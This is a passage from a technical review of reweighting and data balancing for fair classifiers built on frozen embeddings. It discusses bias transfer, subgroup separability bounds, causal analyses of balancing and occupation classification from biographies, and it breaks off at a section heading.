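By the same calculation, logistic regression on the balanced encoder's embeddings identified about 80 percent of the chosen species' images correctly. Its accuracy on those species was about 8 points lower when the encoder had trained on fewer of their images, and a support vector machine recovered about 6 of those points from the same embeddings. The support vector machine had a smaller gap than logistic regression for all seven encoder training methods in the appendix. Most of the information about the rare birds was still in the embedding, and how much of it the predictions used depended on the classifier.

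Oversampling made no difference, which is unsurprising because the classifier's training data were already balanced. Separate heads apparently did best, but the comparison may overstate their advantage, since a head for the rare species has to distinguish only 50 species. Separate heads also need enough data for each group. When the researchers grouped the birds by 12 plumage colours instead, green birds made up 0.37 percent of the training images. With this grouping, separate heads had an overall accuracy of 49 percent and a gap of 43 points between groups, compared with 80 percent and 14 points for oversampling.

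The groups in the main experiment are sets of species, whereas the groups in the hiring tool are men and women, who can both be surgeons. Dullerud and colleagues' tests on faces are closer to the hiring tool in that respect. When a logistic regression identified celebrities from frozen embeddings of CelebA photographs, it was 8.2 points less accurate for darker skin tones than for lighter ones. Leaving out the darkest tone, found in less than 1 percent of the images, reduced the gap to 1.8 points. But the downstream data in that test were unbalanced too, so the result does not show how much of the gap came from the encoder. Dullerud and colleagues' own remedy, which trains the encoder to keep identity and skin tone apart, widened the gap to 13.1 points.

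An encoder can also pass on a shortcut. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet and trained a network on the altered dataset. They then retrained only the last layer for other tasks, using images without the square. Adding the square to a test image still made the new classifiers more likely to misclassify it.

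Next they tried to remove the bias by adding the square at random to images of every class in the new training data, so that the square no longer predicted the class. Balancing can hardly do better than that, yet the retrained last layer remained partly sensitive to the square. Fine-tuning the whole network on the same data removed the sensitivity. A likely reason is that the frozen encoder represented the square partly through coordinates that the head also needed to recognise objects. A linear head can't ignore a coordinate when the square raises it and use the same coordinate when an animal's fur does.

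They found the same pattern with people. They trained an encoder to tell old faces from young ones using 4,000 old men, 4,000 young women and only 1,000 each of young men and old women. Then they froze the encoder and fitted a new head to other faces, including a set with 2,500 from each of the four groups. The resulting classifier's accuracy depended more on gender than it did when the encoder had been trained on balanced faces. Biases that nobody introduced deliberately can also carry over. ImageNet encoders associate a round yellow shape with tennis balls, and pasting that shape onto test images skewed the predictions of classifiers built on those encoders, even for tasks unrelated to tennis. Classifiers trained from scratch on the same tasks were unaffected.

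Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic, but they always trained every layer. They started from an encoder trained to recognise gender and fine-tuned it on 1,024 images for each of 11 CelebA attributes. For seven attributes, the resulting classifiers were no more biased than those built from less gendered encoders. Some bias carried over for the other four, including earrings and bags under the eyes. The difference disappeared with enough fine-tuning data, about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. They suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because of the frozen layers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the gender bias in Salman and colleagues' age classifier also survived fine-tuning of the whole network. The frozen-layer experiments are still the relevant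 ones for a company that can't update its encoder, and in those experiments balanced data did not fully remove the inherited shortcut.

### A limit on what the group mix can change

It would be useful to know in advance whether changing the mix of groups will make any difference to the head. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, propose that the answer depends on how far apart the groups' embeddings lie. They measure this by the total variation distance between two probability distributions μ and ν:

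TV(μ, ν) = sup_S |μ(S) − ν(S)|

S is any region of the embedding space, and "sup" means choosing the region where the two distributions differ most. If 30 percent of female surgeons' embeddings fall in some region but only 20 percent of male surgeons' do, the distance is at least 0.1. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means d apart, it equals 2Φ(d/2) − 1, which is 0.04 for d = 0.1 and 0.38 for d = 1.

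The idea builds on earlier work on medical images. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) examined how easily a model can tell which group a patient belongs to, and found that biased training data affect models differently depending on the answer. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) explains why with a standard identity:

p(y | x) = Σ_a p(y | x, a) · p(a | x)

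When p(a | x) is close to 0 or 1, the model can in effect detect the group and apply a separate rule to it. Across eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, the AUC for predicting the group from the image ranged from 0.642 to 0.986. Alloula and colleagues compare groups within each label, so if a disease is more common among men, for example, that difference does not count as separation between the groups.

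Suppose that, for surgeons and for nurses alike, the distance between men's and women's embeddings is at most ε. Take any two heads trained on the same frozen embedding. The theorem then limits how much their accuracy on group a can differ:

|Acc₁(a) − Acc₂(a)| ≤ 2ε + |Acc₁ − Acc₂|

Acc₁ and Acc₂, when written without a group, are the two heads' overall accuracies. "Accuracy" here means balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on surgeons and on nurses.

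The proof takes only a few steps. A head labels people surgeons when their embeddings fall in some region S. If women are a share π of all surgeons in the test data, the distribution of all surgeons' embeddings is

μ_all = π μ_women + (1 − π) μ_men

and therefore

μ_women − μ_all = (1 − π)(μ_women − μ_men)

The difference on the right is at most ε for any region, so the share of female surgeons that a head correctly labels is within ε of the share of all surgeons that it correctly labels. The same goes for nurses. Each head's accuracy on women is within ε of its overall accuracy, so the gap between two heads' accuracies on women is at most the gap between their overall accuracies plus 2ε.

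The proof gives slightly more than the theorem. Keeping the factor (1 − π) changes 2ε to ε when women make up half of each occupation in the test data. The proof also works for the true positive rate alone. It doesn't depend on how the heads were trained, so it covers every choice of sample weights.

Suppose a single coordinate averages +1.5 for male surgeons, +1.4 for female surgeons, −1.5 for male nurses and −1.4 for female nurses, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Then ε is 0.04. Suppose also that half the test data are women. Women's balanced accuracy is 91.9 percent with a head that uses a cut-off of 0 and 89.4 percent with one that uses 0.5, a difference of 2.6 points before rounding. Overall accuracy differs by 2.5 points. Under the theorem, the difference for women could be as large as 2 × 4 + 2.5 = 10.5 points, so the limit is valid but loose.

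When separation is low, group weights have little to repair, because no head's true positive rate gap can exceed ε, by the definition of total variation distance. Changing the mix also can't affect women's results much unless it affects everyone's.

High separation between groups does not determine whether reweighting will help. In the earlier example of a weaker label signal, the distance between male and female surgeons is 0.38, but giving all women more weight changed no decisions. In the example of a group-specific label signal, the distance is 0.71, and weighting the genders equally helped women but hurt men somewhat. The theorem only limits how much accuracy can change, so a highly separated embedding can still have a large gap between groups that reweighting them will not change. A spurious feature can also increase the distance, even if it carries no information about a person's job.

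### How well separation predicts the effect of balancing

Alloula and colleagues tested the idea on four datasets. For each attribute, such as gender, they built eleven training sets of equal size, varying one group's share from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. They retrained the last layer on each set and fitted a straight line to each group's performance as its share grew. They ran every experiment nine times.

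The clearest case uses handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, coloured red or green, and the task was to tell even digits from odd ones. Accuracy on low or high digits fell sharply when the training data contained few of that group, but the mix of colours hardly mattered. In the encoder's embeddings, low and high digits were about twice as far apart as red and green ones, which were about as far apart as random halves of the data. This makes sense because learning that 2 and 4 are even does not teach a head anything about 8, while a red 4 has the same shape as a green one.

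The other tasks were detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR), recognising malignant skin lesions (HAM10000) and recognising toxic comments (CivilComments). In all three, the loss was more sensitive to the mix when the groups' embeddings were more separated. Technical attributes, such as the angle of an X-ray, usually separated the embeddings more than demographic ones did.

The researchers also tested whether balance matters most for groups that were rare in the encoder's training data, groups on which the encoder already did badly, or groups with unbalanced labels. None of these three more familiar explanations held consistently across datasets. For example, patients with medical devices visible on their X-rays made up less than a quarter of the encoder's data but gained almost nothing from a larger share later. On CivilComments, however, sensitivity to balance correlated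 strongly with both initial accuracy (0.93) and label imbalance (−0.95). That dataset has only six attributes, one of them a random split, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right for text.

For a head on a frozen embedding, the size of the effect matters more than the correlation. The table gives the estimated change in a group's balanced accuracy as that group's share of the training data rises from 0 to 100 percent. Changes are in percentage points, averaged over the two groups.

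| Dataset and attribute | Last layer retrained | Whole network fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays: portable or fixed scanner | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Chest X-rays: frontal or side view | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| Chest X-rays: gender | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Chest X-rays: white or non-white | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Skin lesions: source of the image | 2.0 | 12.9 |
| Skin lesions: sex | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Comments: mention of sexual orientation | 0.0 | 9.4 |
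| Comments: mention of race | 0.4 | 3.7 |

When only the last layer could change, even replacing the entire training set with examples from the other group moved accuracy by at most 2 points. For comments that mention sexual orientation, the head's probabilities improved, as measured by the loss, but its accuracy did not. The effects may be small partly because the encoder had already trained on the same task with the natural mix of groups, which left the new head little to learn about either group.

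The experiments with two large radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, are closer to the hiring tool. Both were general-purpose encoders trained on more than a million images each, with embeddings of 1,024 and 768 numbers. Alloula and colleagues fitted a single layer to 16,000 of these embeddings to detect fluid around the lungs. Imaging attributes were again the most separated, followed by age, ethnicity and gender. Balancing the data by gender or race did little, while balancing by view or type of scanner raised average accuracy across the groups by about 2 to 3 points. An average can hide a loss for one group, so someone who cares about both the average and the individual groups should check them separately. The correlation between separation and sensitivity ranged from 0.60 to 0.95.

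The method used to estimate separation weakens the link between the theorem and the experiments. It calculates the distance for each coordinate separately, using 50-bin histograms, and averages the results. The theorem needs the distance between the full distributions, which can be much larger. If men and women differ by a tenth of a standard deviation on each of 768 independent coordinates, the average distance per coordinate is 0.04, but the distance between the full distributions is 0.83. At that distance, the theorem places no limit on the change. The estimate is also biased upwards in small samples. On the skin-lesion data, even random splits had an estimated distance above 0.25. The estimate is therefore better used to rank attributes, with a random split as the baseline, than as a guarantee.

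To test whether separation causes sensitivity, the researchers added a penalty during the encoder's training that pulled the groups' average embeddings together. The estimated distance fell by 13 percent, and the effect of the mix on accuracy fell from 1 point to zero. But overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4 to 73.7 percent, so the encoder may have lost information that both groups' results depended on.

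These findings are a reason to doubt that balancing by gender will help much with a given frozen embedding. They may not hold for biographies, because men and women may describe the same job in different words, while fluid around the lungs may look much the same in both. Alloula and colleagues also warn that people could misuse low separation as an excuse not to collect data from marginalised groups. A comparison of white with non-white patients could show no effect of balance even if balance matters a great deal for one group within the "non-white" category.

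### Checks before weighting

Before choosing weights, the company can run some low-compute checks on its frozen embeddings. They all need held-out biographies with known occupation and gender.

A sensible first check is the AUC within each gender, using an unweighted head. As in the earlier Gaussian examples, similar AUCs mean that a better cut-off can close the gap, while a lower AUC for women needs further checks.

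Small cells make this comparison noisy. Suppose the company holds out 1,000 biographies in its usual proportions, including 50 female surgeons and 50 male nurses, and the AUC is about 0.9 for both genders. By a standard approximation, chance alone could produce a 6 or 7 point difference in AUC between men and women. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), a study of chest X-ray models, estimates the uncertainty of its gaps by redrawing the test data 500 times, keeping each patient's images together. The company should redraw its test data the same way, keeping each person's biographies together.

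If the head ranks women less accurately, the company can train another on women alone to find out whether the label signal is group-specific or weak. If the new head does no better, there may be too few women to learn from. To check, the company can train a head on an equally small sample of men. If that head does well on men, sample size alone is probably not the problem.

*A4-MR* (2026) runs this kind of test on brain scans, with classifiers trained on women, on men or on both. The classifiers trained on both detected Alzheimer's disease with an AUC of 0.870 for women and 0.892 for men, a difference that was not statistically significant. For estimating brain age, however, training only on the other sex gave worse results with every encoder compared. The answer can depend on the task, so the company would need to repeat the test for each pair of occupations.

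A classifier can fail on a group even when the embedding contains useful information about it. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), a study of encoders for gene-activity data, tested six training losses, several of them based on reweighting. For one encoder, none of the six produced a classifier that could recognise a rare type of brain cell. A balanced logistic regression on the same embeddings scored 0.175, while the best of the six classifiers scored zero. The comparison somewhat favours the logistic regression, because it was fitted within the larger test set, while the original classifiers had only three training examples of that cell type. But the embedding clearly contained some information that the original classifiers did not use.

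The company can draw the learning curve described earlier by keeping the men's data fixed, training heads on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the women's biographies, and plotting the error for women each time. If the error is still falling when all the women's biographies are used, adding more should help.

Alloula and colleagues found that fitting a formula to the curve is an unreliable way to predict where it would level off. They tried a published model in which a group's loss falls towards a floor as the group and the whole dataset grow. For one X-ray view, they estimated the floor at 0 with a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is far too imprecise to be useful. The company can safely conclude only whether the curve is still falling over the range it has measured.

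The last check is to train a probe, a classifier that predicts gender from the embedding, on surgeons and nurses separately. In the earlier example of a spurious feature, the embedding held no information about gender beyond occupation. A probe trained on all the company's biographies would still have an AUC of 0.89 because most surgeons in the data are men, but within each occupation the AUC would be 0.5. Training on both occupations together can also hide gender information. In the example of a weaker label signal, a linear probe trained this way would detect no gender information, while one trained on surgeons alone would have an AUC of 0.76.

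The probe also gives a rough lower bound on total variation distance. If it identifies gender correctly for a fraction q of new surgeons, with equal numbers of men and women, the distance is at least 2q − 1. An accuracy of 60 percent means a distance of at least 0.2. But the distance may be large even if a linear probe does no better than chance. If men's and women's embeddings have the same average but women's are more scattered, a linear probe will miss the difference, even though the scatter can cause many more errors for women. The company should therefore also try a more flexible probe.

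A successful probe doesn't show that the hiring tool uses gender. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), a study of tissue images, makes the same point about clinical models and adds that a performance gap between groups doesn't prove that a model uses demographic information either. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* measures encoding and performance separately, with linear probes for demographic attributes and a diagnostic head for how often sick patients are called healthy.

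The company can also test the effect of the group mix directly, because a linear head trains quickly on stored embeddings. It can repeat Alloula and colleagues' experiment with eleven mixes of men and women and plot the results for each cell. Measuring separation is more useful earlier, when the company has a small labelled sample and must decide whether to pay for more biographies of women, more from a particular country, or more of any kind.

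## Hidden confounders and entangled features

Joint balancing makes occupation independent of gender in the weighted data, but the head's predictions can still depend on gender. Suppose the four cells are already the same size, so joint balancing changes nothing. Suppose also that the embedding contains a single yes-or-no feature, perhaps an assertive writing style, that appears in every biography except those of female nurses. Two thirds of the people with the feature are surgeons, so the best possible head gives everyone with the feature a score of 2/3 and female nurses a score of 0. Men's scores then average 2/3 and women's 1/3. With a cut-off of 1/2, the tool labels every male nurse a surgeon, but no female nurse.

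Schrouff and colleagues work through an abstract version of this example and use causal graphs to explain when balancing fails.

### Four causal graphs

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Two variables can be correlated without an arrow between them if they share a cause. For example, the company may have collected some biographies from a surgical society whose members are mostly men and others from a nursing site whose members are mostly women. The source, U, then affects both the occupation Y and the gender A of the people in the data. Schrouff and colleagues call a link "purely spurious" when it arises only through non-causal paths like this one.

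They divide the input into label features L, which have a causal link to the label but not to the group, group features G, which have a causal link to the group but not to the label, and mixed features M, which have causal links to both. They then ask whether the risk (average loss) of a model trained on balanced data is stable when the correlation between label and group changes, and whether the model is optimal, meaning that no other model has a lower risk. Stability alone isn't worth much, because even a model that gives everyone the same score has a stable risk as long as the share of surgeons stays the same.

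| Situation | Arrows | Stable after balancing? | Optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes features | U→Y, U→A, Y→L, A→G | Yes | Yes |
| Features cause label | U→Y, U→A, L→Y, A→G | Yes | No |
| Second unbalanced factor V | As in the first row, plus V→its own features, with hidden causes linking V to Y and A | No | No |
| Feature shaped by both | U→Y, U→A, Y→L, Y→M, A→M | No | No |

To test these verdicts, the researchers altered two datasets. In the MNIST tests, a network had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five, and the group was determined by the color of a band of noise at the top of the image, either red or blue. In the other test, BERT predicted whether readers had marked an Amazon clothing review as helpful. The group was determined by which meaningless suffix they added to common words, turning "the" into "thexxxx" or "theyyyy".

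| Training data | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy without the correlations | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unbalanced | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| MNIST, jointly balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Amazon, only classes balanced | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Amazon, jointly balanced | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| MNIST with a second factor, jointly balanced | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
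| MNIST with a mixed feature, jointly balanced | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

### When the label causes the features

Balancing worked in the simplest MNIST test. The gap in equalised odds fell from 0.539 to 0.018, and accuracy on images without the correlation rose from 71.7 to 88.0 percent.

Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing gives a stable and optimal model when two conditions hold in the original data. First, the label features must be independent of group among people with the same label. Second, once the group is known, the rest of the input, R, must carry no further information about the label or the label features. The balanced data then satisfy

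Q(y | L, R) ∝ P(y) · P(L | y) · Σ_a P(a) P(R | a)

The final sum is the same for surgeons and nurses, so it cancels when the model compares them, and the best predictor uses only L. The earlier Gaussian example of a spurious feature meets both conditions. The variant in which men's values were all 0.5 higher and women's 0.5 lower fails the first condition. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so balancing may still work when one fails.

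### When the features cause the label

A person's occupation shapes what their biography contains, so in the hiring tool as described, the label helps to cause the input, as it does with the MNIST digits. If the company instead trained the head on recruiters' past decisions about whom to interview, the text would help to cause the label, as it does with the Amazon reviews.

Joint balancing made the Amazon model much fairer, reducing the equalised odds gap from 0.542 to 0.060. Schrouff and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy from 65.8 to 57.4 percent as a major drawback, but the two figures come from different test sets. On reviews with no link between suffix and helpfulness, the balanced model was 2.5 points more accurate than the model trained on the original data. Their tests with an added fairness penalty give better evidence that balancing wastes information, because models trained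 on the original data were more accurate than balanced ones across a range of correlations.

The waste arises because the weights depend on the label, which the features helped to produce. Suppose half the reviews with each suffix are clear and half are vague. Because of a hidden factor linked to the suffix, readers mark as helpful 90 percent of clear "x" reviews, 50 percent of vague "x" reviews, 50 percent of clear "y" reviews and 10 percent of vague "y" reviews. Joint balancing gives unhelpful "x" reviews a weight of 1.67 and helpful ones a weight of 0.71, and does the reverse for "y". This removes the link between suffix and helpfulness but creates one between suffix and clarity, since only 40 percent of "x" reviews in the weighted data are clear, compared with 60 percent of "y" reviews.

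The suffix also still helps predict the label. In the weighted data, readers approve of 79 percent of clear reviews with "x" and 70 percent of those with "y". The conditions for success are therefore not met, so the conclusion that the Amazon model's risk is stable is based on the experiment, not on a theorem.

### A second unbalanced factor

The next MNIST test added a green cross on the left or right of each image. Its position correlated with both the digit and the noise colour, but the researchers balanced only digit and colour. The network learned to use the cross, and its accuracy fell from 76.9 to 64.7 percent on images where the cross was uninformative.

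Image researchers had already encountered this problem. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built the UrbanCars dataset, in which city cars usually appear against city backgrounds and next to city objects such as fire hydrants. Each cue matches the type of car 95 percent of the time. They found that methods for reducing reliance on one cue often increased reliance on the other. *ExMap* (2024) reports the same for deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer on balanced data. Balancing the data for one cue reduced that cue's accuracy gap but widened the other's.

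*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows that this can happen even if the model gives the second cue the same weight as before. In the paper's linear model, cues are binary and independent of one another given the label. A cue that agrees with the label a fraction ρ of the time then raises or lowers the log-odds by log[ρ/(1 − ρ)]. Making one cue uninformative sets its contribution to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Joint balancing has the same effect under these assumptions.

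Suppose the job-related words in a biography point to the right occupation 80 percent of the time, and gender does so 90 percent of the time. Suppose also that seniority does so 85 percent of the time, because most surgeons in the data are senior and most nurses are junior. The table gives the log-odds of "surgeon" for surgeons whose job-related words point to the right occupation. A positive number means the head classifies them as surgeons.

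| Surgeons | No weights | Gender balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Senior men | 5.32 | 3.12 |
| Junior men | 1.85 | −0.35 |
| Senior women | 0.92 | 3.12 |
| Junior women | −2.55 | −0.35 |

In the table, balancing closes the gap between men and women without identifying any additional female surgeons. The gap closes because the head now also misses junior men, whose gender had previously outweighed their lack of seniority. Alavi proves that neutralising one more cue always improves the margin of the worst-off combination, as it does here for junior women, but the improvement may be too small to change the decision. The head classifies all four groups correctly only when the job-related words outweigh the remaining shortcuts combined.

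### Gender leakage from balanced photographs

A company can balance only the factors it has recorded. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied the effects of unrecorded factors, using photographs labelled with objects (COCO) or actions (imSitu). They measured "leakage", which is how accurately a second classifier could guess the gender of the person in a photograph (random guessing gives 50 percent). One version of this classifier received only the correct labels, and another received only the trained network's outputs.

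A network's mistakes should hide some of the gender information in the labels. To account for this, the researchers flipped correct labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as the network, then measured leakage again. They defined bias amplification as the network's leakage minus this adjusted figure.

| | Leakage from labels | Leakage from network | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
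| COCO, original | 67.7% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |

Balancing almost removed gender from the labels but did much less to remove it from the networks' outputs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the networks relied on unlabelled objects. If children often appear in pictures of cooking, a network may learn to associate children with cooking. Children also appear with women more often than with men, so the network will predict cooking too often for women even if the training set shows equal numbers of men and women cooking.

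The explanation is plausible, but the comparison probably exaggerates the amplification. The classifier that predicted gender from labels received only yes-or-no values, while the one that used the network's outputs received continuous scores, which can reveal more. Balancing also cut the COCO training set from 22,826 images to 6,156, and average precision fell from 58.2 to 48.2 percent. Leakage also differs from an error gap, because scores can reveal gender without causing the network to miss more women than men.

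### How much to balance

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that recording more factors and balancing them all fails whether the balancing goes too far or not far enough. Their first example, where it doesn't go far enough, is a training set of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often with each label, but a model can still memorise the word pairs. If it learns that "very good" is always positive, it will misclassify "not very good".

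Balancing pairs of words as well would prevent this, but it can also remove what the model needs to learn. In their second example, the label is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Neither input alone predicts the label, so all the information lies in the combination, and balancing the combinations leaves nothing to learn. They don't know whether an intermediate level of balancing can remove every spurious correlation and keep enough signal.

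These toy examples show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Schwartz and Stanovsky also think some correlations are worth learning, such as the name of the current president, but they make an exception for social biases like the link between gender and profession, where they consider balancing desirable, though still limited. In practice, the company would run out of biographies long before it could balance away all the signal. Ten binary factors plus occupation make 2,048 cells, so 5,000 biographies would average fewer than three per cell.

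### When a feature mixes label and group

The last MNIST test repeated the writing-style example with coloured noise, which had one colour if the digit was below five and the group was 0, and the other colour otherwise. The network was 90.3 percent accurate on balanced data of this kind, but its worst-group accuracy was zero on test images whose colour depended only on the group.

The zero arose because the first colour appeared only on digits below five during training. In the test images, half of the larger digits had that colour, and the network got essentially all of those wrong. The test therefore changed how the colour arose as well as its correlation with the label, which makes it harsher than the other three. If only the correlation had changed, those digits would have kept the second colour, and the network would probably have recognised many of them. But the writing-style example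 shows that a mixed feature can produce unequal errors even when nothing changes after training.

### Adding a fairness penalty

When balancing leaves a gap, it is natural to add a fairness regulariser, a loss term that penalises scores for depending on group. Schrouff and colleagues tested one that measures the distance between the groups' score distributions. They followed *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), which warns that a method designed for one causal structure may not work in another. The penalty should compare groups within each label when the label causes the features, and as a whole when the features cause the label.

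On the original Amazon reviews, a strong enough penalty of the second kind kept accuracy nearly constant as the correlation changed. On the balanced data, medium-strength penalties made accuracy less stable. The clear and vague reviews above show why. In the original data, clarity is unrelated to suffix, so a model can rely on clarity without being penalized. After balancing, clear reviews more often have the suffix "y", so the penalty pushes the model away from clarity, the feature it should use.

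A penalty can also do harm when there is a second factor. In the MNIST test with the green cross, adding a penalty when training on balanced data reduced worst-group accuracy to chance. Schrouff and colleagues think the network came to rely entirely on the cross. With the mixed colour feature, however, a medium-strength penalty after balancing greatly improved worst-group accuracy. In the simplest MNIST test, it made little difference.

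They used these patterns to diagnose a network trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA. Balancing raised its worst-group accuracy from 31.4 to 67.4 percent, and pretraining on ImageNet raised it further to 72.6. A penalty on the unbalanced data cut the equalised odds gap to 0.001, but worst-group accuracy fell to 14.6 percent, presumably because the network now failed men and women alike. They take this fall in accuracy as a sign of an unmeasured second factor, since they would have expected accuracy to level off if the feature were mixed. The evidence is weak, because the standard deviation between runs was 17 points. Even a causal graph that looks correct may not resolve the question, as *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) found two equivalent graphs that led to different fairness outcomes.

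### What carries over to a fixed embedding

Schrouff and colleagues trained or fine-tuned whole networks, so balancing could change the features themselves. When they trained a network on unbalanced MNIST images, a linear probe identified the colour of the noise from the last hidden layer with 99.6 percent accuracy. When they trained it on balanced images, the probe did no better than chance. Balancing can't remove gender information from the hiring company's network in this way.

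A hidden confounder or an entangled feature misleads even the best predictor trained on the balanced data, so freezing the network doesn't help unless the embedding happens to omit the feature responsible. Where reweighting does work, it still works with a frozen network only if a linear head can separate the job information from the gender information.

That doesn't require an embedding free of gender, because a clear record of gender can help a balanced head correct for it. In the variant with men's values 0.5 higher and women's 0.5 lower, a balanced head finds 97.7 percent of male surgeons and 84.1 percent of female surgeons. If the embedding also has a second coordinate that averages +3 for men and −3 for women, with the same standard deviation of 1, a head fitted by least squares subtracts 0.15 times that coordinate from the first. This cancels most of the gender shift, and the head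 finds 93.7 percent of male surgeons and 92.4 percent of female surgeons. If the second coordinate averages only ±0.5, the head can cancel much less of the shift, and it finds 96.9 and 86.0 percent.

Real embeddings may not allow such a neat subtraction. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) used images with a handwritten digit in one half and a correlated object in the other. They replaced each half in turn with the same half of another image and measured how much the network's output changed. In an ordinary network, the object accounted for 69.9 percent of the total change. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised this to 81.6 percent, compared with 95.6 percent for a network trained without the correlation.

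They blame the step that averages the network's features over all positions in the image, which blends digit and object into the same coordinates. When they replaced the plain average with a trained one that could give some positions more weight than others, the object's share rose to 95.2 percent. Accuracy on images that broke the correlation rose less, from 75.6 to 79.0 percent. Text embeddings often involve a similar average over the words of a document, as they did in the biographies experiment. A company that stores only the averaged vector can no longer weight "she" and "surgery" differently.

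## Occupation and sentiment classifiers on frozen text embeddings

For the biographies experiment behind the hiring example, De-Arteaga and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for opening sentences that give a person's name and occupation. The 28 occupations range in size from 1,406 rappers to 118,400 professors.

They turned each biography into numbers in three ways. The first, a "bag of words", records only which words appear. The second is the fixed average of pretrained word vectors described earlier. Each of these feeds a logistic regression. The third, a recurrent neural network, starts from the same word vectors but learns its own representation during training.

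### Gaps that follow the gender balance of an occupation

With all three representations, the classifier tended to miss women in occupations with few women and men in occupations with few men. The correlation between an occupation's share of women and its true positive rate gap was 0.85 for the bag of words, 0.86 for the averaged vectors and 0.82 for the neural network. *Null It Out* (2020) reports a similar correlation of 0.88 with embeddings from BERT, a more sophisticated encoder.

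A spurious feature such as the word "she" would produce this pattern. To measure how much the classifiers relied on gendered words, De-Arteaga's team removed first names from the test biographies and swapped words such as "she" and "he". This changed the predicted occupation for 5.5 percent of biographies with the bag of words, 4.6 percent with the neural network and 12.2 percent with the averaged vectors. The averaged vectors, which are the fixed embedding, may have been the most sensitive because of the averaging.

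To try to reduce the gaps, the researchers removed first names and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "mrs", then retrained the classifiers. Accuracy hardly changed. The gaps shrank but still correlated with the gender balance, with coefficients between 0.71 and 0.74.

Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, summarise the 28 gaps in a single number, the root mean square:

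gap = √[ (1/28) Σ_y (TPR_women,y − TPR_men,y)² ]

Squaring makes large gaps count for more. In their bag-of-words classifier, deleting the gendered words cut this number from 17.3 to 11.1 points, while the average true positive rate fell only from 78.8 to 78.5 percent. The largest gap for a single occupation was still 38.5 points. They had already weighted the loss to compensate for rare occupations, so balancing the classes had not closed the gaps.

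If men and women in the same occupation had statistically identical biographies apart from the deleted words, any classifier would correctly identify the occupation for the same share of each. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether the biographies still differed by training a second classifier to guess gender from the edited text. They used 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of 21 occupations, so occupation gave no clue to gender. The classifier was right 65.5 percent of the time with the bag of words and 68.2 percent with the neural network.

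By the earlier rule for probes, 65.5 percent accuracy means that the total variation distance between men's and women's texts within an occupation averages at least 0.31. Alloula and colleagues' theorem therefore gives little reason to assume that the gender mix won't matter here, although an embedding may lose some of that difference.

The remaining words that revealed the most about gender included "women", "husband" and "mother". The occupation network placed more attention on "women" when trained without pronouns. Too many words correlate with gender to delete them all. Men and women may also specialise in different parts of the same occupation, in which case some of those words describe the job itself.

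Pretrained word vectors create another problem if the company edits only its training data. On unedited biographies, the network trained without "she" placed more attention on the word than a network trained with it. The pretrained vector for "she" resembles those of other gendered words, so the network could respond to "she" even though the word was absent from its training data.

### How unequal rates compound an imbalance

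Let π be the share of women among the people in an occupation, and let r_w and r_m be the true positive rates for women and men. Out of N people, the classifier finds Nπr_w women and N(1 − π)r_m men, so

women found / men found = [π / (1 − π)] × (r_w / r_m)

If r_w is less than r_m, the last factor is below 1, so women's share of the people found is smaller than π. When women are already a minority, the classifier makes the imbalance worse. This is De-Arteaga and colleagues' compounding theorem, and its proof requires no assumptions about the classifier. They argue that if past discrimination caused the imbalance, the classifier compounds an injustice.

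Women are 14.6 percent of the surgeons in the test data. The bag-of-words classifier correctly identifies 54.5 percent of the female surgeons and 71 percent of the male surgeons. Out of 1,000 surgeons, it would identify about 80 of the 146 women and 606 of the 854 men, so women would be 11.6 percent of the surgeons identified.

If the two rates were equal, the last factor would be 1 and women's share would be 14.6 percent. Finding 71 percent of both groups would give 104 women and 606 men, and finding 30 percent of both would give the same share. For women to be half of the surgeons found, their rate would have to be 5.8 times the men's, for example if the classifier found every female surgeon but only 17 percent of the male ones. Equal rates keep the classifier from adding to the imbalance but don't reduce it, so a recruiter who wants more women on the shortlist would need something else,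 such as a quota.

The effect grows if only the people the classifier finds in one round can enter the next. With the two rates for surgeons held fixed, women's share would fall from 14.6 to 4.4 percent after five rounds. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds and let the gap widen as women became rarer, which speeds up the decline. Real candidate pools also gain new people, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast.

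### Reweighting with two frozen encoders

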